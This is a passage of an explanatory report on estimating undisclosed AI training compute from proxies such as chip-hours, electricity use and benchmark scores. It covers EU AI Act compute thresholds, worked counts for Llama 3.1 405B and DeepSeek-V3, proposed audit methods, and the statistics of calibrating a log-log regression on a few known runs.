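# Estimating undisclosed AI training compute from proxies calibrated on known training runs

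## Training compute and why outsiders must estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an AI model. Researchers use it to measure a model's scale and roughly gauge its capability, and in the European Union it helps determine a developer's legal duties. Many developers of leading models do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from observable proxies such as a data center's cooling equipment, a site's electricity use or a released model's test scores. They calibrate these estimates on the minority of training runs whose compute is known.

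Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centers use, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in training. Because data centers hold different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilization.

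### Two ways of counting

With the right records, anyone can work out a run's total from the model or from the machines.

The count from the model starts with its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and with its tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, uses the same ratio. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the total is

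C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, repeats included. The European Commission (2025), in an annex to its guidelines for AI developers, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the model. For these P must cover the active parameters alone, and an analyst who knows only the headline size will overshoot.

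The count from the machines is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilization. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI's image model ImageGPT: 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI supplied only the chip type and the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit number format, on the ground that a large company would have used it in 2020, and assumed the 30% utilization as well. It gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs, and at 50% the same record would yield 1.35 × 10^22. An unreported number format can do more damage: for the medical language model MedBERT, Epoch AI puts the possible effect at a factor of four. It prefers the count from the model whenever the details allow, and where a developer has published both sets of details, each count checks the other.

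Both bodies count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, but they differ on what belongs to a training run. Epoch AI records the training total, including any pretrained base model, and keeps later fine-tuning in a separate column. For models that may fall under its strictest rules, the European Commission wants a cumulative figure covering pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The developer need not count failed experiments, model evaluations or the training of a larger parent model from which a smaller one learns. It can also leave out recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Recomputation still draws power, so an estimate based on electricity use will include operations that the legal figure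 omits.

### Capacity, final runs and the developer's total

Public discussion often runs together three quantities that can differ by a factor of ten or more.

A data center's capacity is a rate of computation, so converting it into training compute requires knowing how long and how heavily the chips were used to train a given model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at peak. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days at 40% utilization, it would perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At the same rate, it would take less than five hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the strictest European rules.

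The owner of a site also may not use all of it for training, or use it at all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Much of the work is inference, which means running finished models for customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and the other half went to research and training.

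"Training compute" usually means the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, used in the final run that trains the model the developer releases.

A developer's total spending on research and training compute is much larger than the cost of its final training runs, because it includes smaller trial runs, synthetic data generation and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two amounts at three developers. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents, then estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each released model, an assumed utilization and an assumed rental price per chip-hour. Final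 runs came to 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model whose compute is undisclosed; without that model family, the share drops to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher. Even so, an analyst who attributed a developer's whole research budget to a single run would overstate that run's compute several times over.

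### Who needs the figure

Lawmakers regulate AI models by training compute because a developer can calculate it before a model is finished, when little else can be measured. The main example is the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as having systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

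According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Checking this requires the original developer's compute figure.

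The United States set its own threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, one of the Biden administration's last acts, which imposed requirements on models above 10^26 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed fixed thresholds like this one. They counted roughly 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103–306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45–148).

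Proposals for international treaties on AI also often rely on training compute, usually by capping the amount used in any one run. Enforcing such a cap takes more than accurate reporting, since a state that intends to exceed it will not report the run. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats verification as a problem for undeclared runs as well as declared ones. Outside estimates matter most for undeclared runs, where there is no reported number to check.

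Researchers who study the pace of AI need the figure too. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Such growth rates are estimated from incomplete records. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had a compute value. Kumar and Manning used the same database for their forecast.

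### What developers disclose

European law has not made training compute public. A regulator can now demand the figure, but journalists, academics and foreign governments cannot. Developers must document the computational resources and energy used to make a model and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and the Commission must keep confidential business information secret. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and include evaluating models, restricting market access and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

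The public record of training compute therefore consists largely of estimates. Around mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated its evidence as high-precision for nine of them, low-precision for fourteen and speculative for ten. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute figure; Epoch AI inferred from their performance and their developers' resources that they belonged on the list. Inflection-2 was the only model for which it cited a total that the developer had announced. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold.

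Outside estimates can be too uncertain to show whether a model is above or below a legal threshold. Epoch AI's database has three confidence grades, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the narrowest interval around that value would run from 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the European threshold. The Commission asks developers, who have the internal records, for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

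The largest public estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still called it the largest known training run. The summary gives no figure for any 2026 model, though estimates for individual closed models from that year may exist elsewhere. If the fivefold annual trend had continued, a leading run a year after Grok 4 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, but it seems likelier that the largest recent runs are missing from the public record, because the capacity to carry them out kept expanding.

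Developers disclose a little more about their computing capacity. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in gigawatts. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's machines, is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

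### The method in outline

Outsiders estimate training compute in the same steps whatever signal they use. An analyst chooses a proxy, an observable quantity that varies with training compute, and collects reference runs, for which records give the true compute. The analyst then fits the relation between the two, a step called calibration, and uses it to estimate the compute in an undisclosed case from the observed proxy. Epoch AI does this with benchmarks. It fits a curve for each test to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curves to estimate an undisclosed model's compute from its scores. Proxies based on cooling, heat or electricity require an extra step, because they give the power or activity of a whole site and the analyst must still work out what share went into one model.

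All of these estimates depend on the undisclosed run resembling the reference runs and producing a signal that can be distinguished from the background. Runs below a certain size, called the detection limit, produce no such signal. A few hundred chips training a model inside a large data center need no visible change to the cooling plant and add little to the site's electricity use, and a model that its developer never releases has no public test scores. If no signal is found, the compute is probably below some ceiling, but it may still be well above zero. Public databases also cover smaller models less completely. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met the criteria for its database of notable models. Neither number includes models that developers have kept private.

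## Reference runs whose compute is known from records

A reference run can calibrate a proxy only if its compute comes from records that do not depend on that proxy. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing compute figures in its database from benchmark scores, and it advises excluding those entries from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. An analyst who calibrates electricity use against a compute figure derived from electricity use is also reasoning in a circle, which is harder to spot when the figure comes without its derivation.

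The proxy also has to be observable for the reference run. If a developer publishes its token count but not where and when it trained the model, the run can be used to calibrate estimates from benchmark scores but not from satellite images. The record and the proxy must cover the same work, too. A token count usually describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, whereas an electricity meter also measures the power used by fine-tuning, crashed jobs and everything else in the building.

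### Grades of evidence

Records differ in how far an outsider can check them. The best record would come from an *audited* run, in which an independent party has compared the developer's figure with logs or hardware, or has rerun parts of the training. An *open* run comes with public code, data and logs, so anyone with the skill can recount the operations. For a *reported* run, the developer has published the inputs, such as parameters, tokens and chip-hours, and outsiders take them on trust. For an *inferred* run, outsiders have estimated the inputs from news reports, budgets or the model's performance.

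These grades are based on who can check a figure, unlike Epoch AI's confidence labels, which describe how wide its error is. Epoch AI gives its best label to any model whose compute, size and dataset size the developer has directly reported, because it sees little room for error. That is reasonable if the report is honest and complete. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4's compute from secondhand reports about its hardware and training time, so the estimate gets the widest interval, from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A regression that treated such a point as known would be fitting one set of estimates to another.

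### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, counted both ways

Two training runs reported in 2024 have enough published detail to estimate compute both from the model's parameters and training tokens and from the chip-hours used. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the parameters and tokens, and the model card gives the chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives all three figures. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in 16-bit formats.

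| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion (of 671 billion) |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Compute counted from the model | 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800, pre-training) |
| Operations at full 16-bit speed | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Implied utilization | 34.5% | 34.6% |

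Meta reports training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, attributes the same figure to the Austrian regulator RTR. The agreement adds little evidence, because anyone who multiplies Meta's published inputs will get the same result.

The last row of the table is the model count divided by the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. This ratio is a check on whether the inputs are plausible together, not a second measurement of compute, but it can catch gross errors. For example, putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too much and would have required the chips to run at six times their peak speed.

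An outsider with only the chip-hours in the table would have to assume a utilization rate, which makes the estimate less precise. Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% would put Llama 3.1 405B between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 between 2.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24. Both model counts fall in the lower part of these ranges, and assuming 40% would overestimate each by about 16%.

Number formats can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, which doubles the H800's peak speed, but it used only about 17% of that peak. Someone who knew about the 8-bit training and applied the customary 40% utilization to the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the count from the model.

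DeepSeek's chip-hour total also seems to have been calculated from a measured training speed and the token count, rather than summed from the cluster's logs. Its report gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2.664 million. The total may therefore omit hours lost to failures or restarts.

### The gap to reported utilization

Meta reports a utilization of 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length. Combined with the chip-hours, that gives 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10–25% more than the count from the model.

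Lost time probably explains part of the difference. Meta's percentages are for training at a steady pace, but chip-hours can include time when the run had stopped. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and put effective training time at over 90%, so several percent of the hours may have produced nothing. The model card also does not separate pre-training from later stages, so some of its hours may have gone to work outside the 15.6 trillion tokens.

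The formula itself accounts for some of the rest. It counts six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the sequence. The amount of attention compute depends on sequence length as well as model size. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, an internal width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8% to the total if the count includes every pair of tokens, or 4% if it includes only the pairs the model uses.

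The choice of what to count seems to matter more for DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a utilization of about 39% if only the attention operations that affect the result are counted, and about 44% if all are. The published pre-training hours appear to assume an uninterrupted pace, so lost time probably doesn't explain the difference from 34.6%. A reported percentage can therefore shift by about ten points with no change in how the chips ran, and an analyst needs to use it with the counting rule that produced it.

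None of these figures includes recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Calibrating electricity use on the declared figure builds that operator's rate of recomputation into the fit, which will then misestimate the compute of developers with a different rate.

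### Open runs of 2025 and 2026

Fully open models offer better records at a smaller scale. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia among the models released with their data and training recipe. Apertus, a Swiss public project from 2025, includes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that model, a sixth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B, also from 2025, was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

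If the training data is public, an outsider can count the tokens, but it is harder to verify that the published recipe produced the published model. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and different chips add in different orders. A faithful rerun on other hardware therefore ends with slightly different parameters, and an auditor cannot tell whether rounding or an undisclosed change caused the difference.

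Donaghy and colleagues removed that ambiguity for Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, by fixing the order of every operation. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps, so an auditor can replay any single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps. The run is audited only once those checks cover all of it.

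The number of operations depends on the model's dimensions and the number of steps, so a compute count does not need bit-for-bit agreement. The replay adds evidence that the stated steps, rather than some longer or different training, led to the released model. However, the fixed order of operations makes the chips run slower than they otherwise would, so Open-1B is a poor guide to the utilization or power use of an ordinary run.

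### What European law requires developers to estimate

The EU's AI Act requires developers to produce compute figures that outsiders could use as reference points if they ever became public. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define two quantities. For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. The developer needs the broader cumulative total to test a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

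If a developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the reported total. The total excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, or to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers. Two developers could therefore run similar hardware for similar periods and report quite different totals.

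A developer must estimate the compute before the large pre-training run starts. Even if it does not expect to cross the threshold, it must monitor its actual and planned compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life. A developer that notifies the European Commission gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes the estimation method and any approximations.

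Developers may use any method, and the guidelines describe the two familiar counts. For a cluster with several types of chip, the guidelines use an average peak speed weighted by the number of each type. Where the number of chips changed, they count each period separately and add the results. The estimate need only be within the 30% margin "in the providers' best judgement", and the developer must document its assumptions and uncertainties. No outside test backs that margin. The three counts for Llama 3.1 405B (3.8, 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP) are all within 30% of one another.

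A hardware count can be far off, as one of the guidelines' own examples shows. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train, according to its model card. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For a model of that size, this much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest dataset among the other examples. More likely, the chips ran well below 50% utilization or the hours include other work, so the true figure could be several times lower.

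*Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standardised methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There may be no official records for small open models, because according to the European Commission, developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level can be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities.

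### Who checks, and whether anyone has audited a frontier run

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for checking. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help with checking compute because the relevant logs are kept inside the company.

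The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions, one about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects.

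A limited search found no public report of an independent audit of a frontier run's compute. Unpublished audits may exist, since the AI Office could check a figure without publishing it and a developer could hire an auditor privately. Either way, outsiders have no audited frontier run to calibrate against.

Researchers are developing ways to reduce the work such audits require. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the training program record a compact fingerprint of the model and its data at every update, in a signed chain that later edits would break. An auditor can then replay a random sample of updates, and a larger sample gives a better chance of catching a false one. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The largest model they tested had about 1/200 as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The chain records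 only the updates that produced one model, so it would omit compute used in abandoned attempts.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a secure processor on each chip count the operations behind every intermediate result and attach the tally to that result as a verifiable receipt. The tally has to record where operations came from, or the system would count the same work twice when results from many chips combine. A run on such hardware would have an audit trail, but the method cannot recover records for existing models.

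### How the known runs differ from the unknown ones

Most developers that publish details of their training runs also release their models' weights. Many of the runs that outsiders most want to estimate belong to companies that do neither. A closed developer may get different utilization from its chips, or a different benchmark score from the same amount of compute. If it needs less compute to reach a given score, a fit to open models will overstate how much it used.

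The known figures also describe pre-training much better than post-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 chip-hours out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. A year later, DeepSeek said that post-training its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. Much of that post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating text uses chips differently from pre-training on it, so a utilization of 35% from 2024 may not apply to reinforcement learning.

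Good records are scarce even among open models. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, sorted popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, by how much their developers had disclosed. Of 4,387 language-model repositories, only 390 had detailed information such as hardware, chip-hours or FLOP. Another 3,053 had little more than a parameter count, and some lacked even that. Most of these models had training runs far smaller than a frontier run. Llama 3.1 405B is the largest run counted here, and Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 13 times as high. To estimate a run that large, an analyst has to extrapolate the fitted relation well past its last reliable data point.

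Reference runs become outdated quickly. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading 2024 language models from benchmarks, it used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because older ones needed more compute for the same score. Restricting the set this way makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer points to fit. Hardware also changes, so a relation between power and compute derived from H100 clusters will be wrong for chips that do more operations per watt.

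The sites can be unrepresentative too. Apertus was trained on a public supercomputer in Lugano that takes its cooling water from the lake. The run has excellent documentation, but because of the lake cooling it would help very little in calibrating a method that counts cooling units on a roof.

### No end-to-end calibration so far

The limited search also found no study that fits a remote physical signal, such as heat or visible cooling equipment, directly to the compute of audited training runs. Benchmark methods fit scores to the compute of the same models, but most of those compute figures are reported rather than audited. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training is recognisable in a facility's power use, but it uses simulated power data and does not estimate total compute.

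Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates carbon emissions from training compute, chip family and how clean the local electricity is. In this regression, a tenfold increase in compute goes with a roughly sevenfold increase in emissions. They compared their estimates with the emissions developers disclosed for 292 models. After they removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed emissions and 82% were within a factor of 3.

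Another of their tests gave a more favorable result. When they hid some of the information about well-documented models and filled it back in, 90% of the estimates for partial disclosures stayed within a factor of about 1.2. That test measures how well the method reproduces its own answers, so the comparison with disclosed emissions is the better guide to accuracy.

Even disclosed emissions may not be independent of compute records. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta disclosed 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Wang and colleagues estimated 8,176. At the H100's rated 700 watts, 30.84 million chip-hours would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Dividing Meta's figure by that energy gives 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a plausible value for grid electricity, so Meta probably calculated its emissions from chip-hours and rated power. If so, the close match between the two emissions figures is little evidence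 of what a meter at the site would have recorded.

Present methods therefore calibrate separate steps of the estimate on different data. Epoch AI's formula for the power draw of a training run, a typical example, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. The first factor comes from the specifications of one Nvidia server and the second from Google's disclosures about its data centers. To convert power to compute, an analyst still needs a utilization rate, perhaps the 35% from Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Each value is defensible where it was measured, but the errors could add up or cancel out when an analyst combines the values for an unknown site. Measuring the combined error would require at least one run with a verified operation count, a known location and outside measurements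 taken during training.

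## Fitting a proxy to a small set of reference runs

With a handful of reference runs, an analyst can fit a straight line relating the logarithm of training compute to the logarithm of a proxy, then use the line to estimate an undisclosed run's compute. The arithmetic takes minutes, but it is harder to estimate the error and to judge whether the new run is similar enough to the reference runs for the line to apply.

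### Why the fit uses logarithms

Training runs differ in size by many powers of ten. Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, so without logarithms, a 10% miss on a run of 10^26 FLOP would count as much as a 100% miss on a run of 10^25 FLOP. The one or two largest runs would largely determine the line. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so an error of a factor of two counts the same at any size.

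The errors also tend to multiply. If a developer's chips run at four-fifths of the usual utilization, its compute is a fifth lower than expected whether the run is large or small. Logarithms turn such multiplied errors into added ones of roughly constant size, which is what the regression assumes. The model is

log C = a + b log x + error

where C is training compute, x is the proxy and the logarithms are to base 10. The intercept a sets the level of the line. The slope b gives the rate: when the proxy grows tenfold, compute grows by a factor of 10^b, so a slope of 1 means simple proportion. In Wang and colleagues' regression of carbon emissions on compute, where emissions rose about sevenfold for each tenfold increase in compute, the slope is about 0.85.

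Zero has no logarithm, so a run that left no reading on the proxy cannot enter this fit and needs a different method.

### The fit and its prediction interval

To fit the line, the analyst averages log x and log C over the n reference runs and subtracts these averages from each run's values. Sxx is the sum of the squared differences in log x, and it measures how widely the runs are spread along the proxy. Sxy is the sum of the products of each run's two differences. The slope is b = Sxy/Sxx, and a is set so that the line passes through the point defined by the two averages.

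The residuals are the vertical distances between the runs and the line. Their typical size is the scatter, s, which the analyst calculates by adding up the squared residuals, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit estimates two parameters, a and b, from the same runs. A scatter of 0.15 in log10 units means the line typically misses by a factor of 10^0.15, or about 1.4.

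For a new run whose proxy has the logarithm x0, the 95% prediction interval extends above and below the line by

s t sqrt(1 + 1/n + (x0 − mean)^2/Sxx)

where "mean" is the average log x of the reference runs. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough value of s. It is 2.45 for eight runs and falls toward 1.96 as the number grows. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new run's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the new run lies from the center of the old ones.

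In an invented example, the proxy is electricity used, and eight reference runs have a scatter of 0.15 and an Sxx of 2, so most of them lie within about a factor of 3 of the center, 10 gigawatt-hours. The fitted line has a slope of exactly 1 and passes through 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the center.

| Electricity used by the new run (invented) | Estimated compute | 95% prediction interval | Factor either way |
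|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GWh (center) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 | 2.45 |
| 100 GWh | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 GWh | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^26 to 8.9 × 10^27 | 4.5 |

Leaving out the 1 under the square root would give a factor of only 1.35 at the center. That narrower band reflects only uncertainty about where the line lies, so more than four in ten new runs would fall outside it.

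The interval for the 10 GWh run includes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but on the model's assumptions there is about a 95% chance that the run exceeded the threshold. That probability would be more useful than the ends of the interval to a regulator deciding whether to ask questions.

Adding reference runs helps a lot at first. With the same scatter, the factor at the center would be 5.3 with four runs, compared with 2.45 with eight and about 2.05 with thirty. Even an unlimited number of runs would only lower it to 1.97, because the new run has its own scatter. Halving the scatter to 0.075 would lower the factor to 1.6 with the original eight runs. After about a dozen runs, an analyst therefore gains more from a better proxy, or from separating runs by chip type, than from another run of the same kind.

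For estimates far from the center of the reference runs, the spread of those runs matters more than their number. If the eight runs had an Sxx of 4 instead of 2, the factor at 1,000 GWh would fall from 4.5 to 3.4. Adding one well-documented run much larger than the others therefore helps as much as adding several mid-sized ones.

The example has two limitations that matter more with real data. Eight runs are too few to estimate the scatter precisely, so an observed value of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.33. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last reference run. The eight runs can't test this at 1,000 GWh, so the factor of 4.5 is closer to a minimum.

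With very few runs, an analyst can fix the slope in advance and estimate only the level. In the invented example, a fixed slope of 1 would give an uncertainty factor of about 2.4 at every distance from the center. However, this interval leaves out any uncertainty about the slope itself. If the true slope were 0.9, the estimate at 1,000 GWh would be 1.6 times too high.

### Which variable to regress on which

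The model above regresses compute on the proxy. One could instead regress the proxy on compute and then solve the fitted equation for compute. The two procedures give different lines unless the points lie exactly on a line.

Someone calibrating a thermometer would naturally regress the readings on the true temperatures and then invert the fitted line, because the temperatures are fixed in a laboratory and the errors are in the readings. The statistician Churchill Eisenhart made this argument in 1939. In 1967 Richard Krutchkoff challenged it with computer simulations in which regressing the true value directly on the reading gave a smaller average squared error. Parker, Vining and colleagues recount the dispute that followed in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*. Berkson and Halperin showed that in large samples the direct method has the smaller squared error only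 near the center of the calibration data. Williams objected that average squared error was the wrong measure, because the inverted estimate divides by an estimated slope that could be close to zero, which in theory makes its variance infinite.

The literature uses "inverse" for two opposite procedures. Parker and colleagues call fitting and then inverting "inverse regression", while *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration* (Centner, Massart and de Jong, 1998) uses "inverse" for the direct procedure. That paper found that the direct procedure gave more reliable predictions, by a margin that grew as the measurements became less precise. Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still described the debate as unresolved.

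The choice between the inverted and direct methods hardly matters when the instrument is precise. Parker and colleagues simulated calibrations with six points on a scale from −1 to 1. When the measurement error was 0.1, both methods gave intervals about 0.62 wide at the ends of the scale. When it was 0.5, the intervals at the ends had an average width of 6.5 for the inverted method and 2.9 for the direct one. Both captured the true value about 95% of the time, but both were wider than the whole scale. With four of the six points bunched in the middle, the inverted interval at one end had an average width of 20.

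Their algebra also shows that the two methods err in opposite directions. The direct estimate is too close to the average of the reference cases, and the inverted estimate is slightly too far from it. In the invented example, the inverted line has a slope of 1.07 instead of 1, which raises the estimate by 17% at 100 GWh and 36% at 1,000 GWh. If the scatter were 0.5, the slope would be 1.75 and the two estimates at 100 GWh would differ by a factor of 5.6.

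The direct method pulls estimates toward the average of the reference runs. This helps if the undisclosed run comes from the same population as those runs, because an extreme reading is then partly luck. But outsiders mostly want estimates for runs larger than any on record, and for those the direct method will tend to give low estimates, so the inverted estimate seems safer to lead with. If the two differ by more than a few tens of percent, an analyst should publish both, since the gap shows how much the answer depends on the choice of method.

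A compute estimate obtained by inverting the fit needs its own interval. The usual approximation divides the half-width of the proxy's prediction interval by the slope. A stricter method, which goes back to the statistician Edgar Fieller, keeps every value of compute compatible with the observed proxy. If the data cannot rule out a slope of zero, that set can be unbounded. With eight runs, a fitted slope of 1, and squared deviations of log compute from its mean that sum to 2, this happens at the 95% level once the proxy's residual standard deviation exceeds about 0.58. An unbounded interval is a valid result, and it means the proxy has not been shown to vary with compute.

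### When the proxy itself is misread

Random errors in reading the proxy flatten the fitted line, because regression of compute on the proxy treats every proxy value as exact. An analyst working remotely may miscount equipment in an image or guess at a meter's coverage, and such errors spread the points out sideways. The slope shrinks by the ratio of the true variance in log x to the total variance, which includes the errors. If the true values of log x have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reading errors have one of 0.2 (a factor of about 1.6), the ratio is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A true slope of 1 would come out as 0.86, and the compute estimate for a proxy value two powers of ten above the center would be too low by a factor of 1.9.

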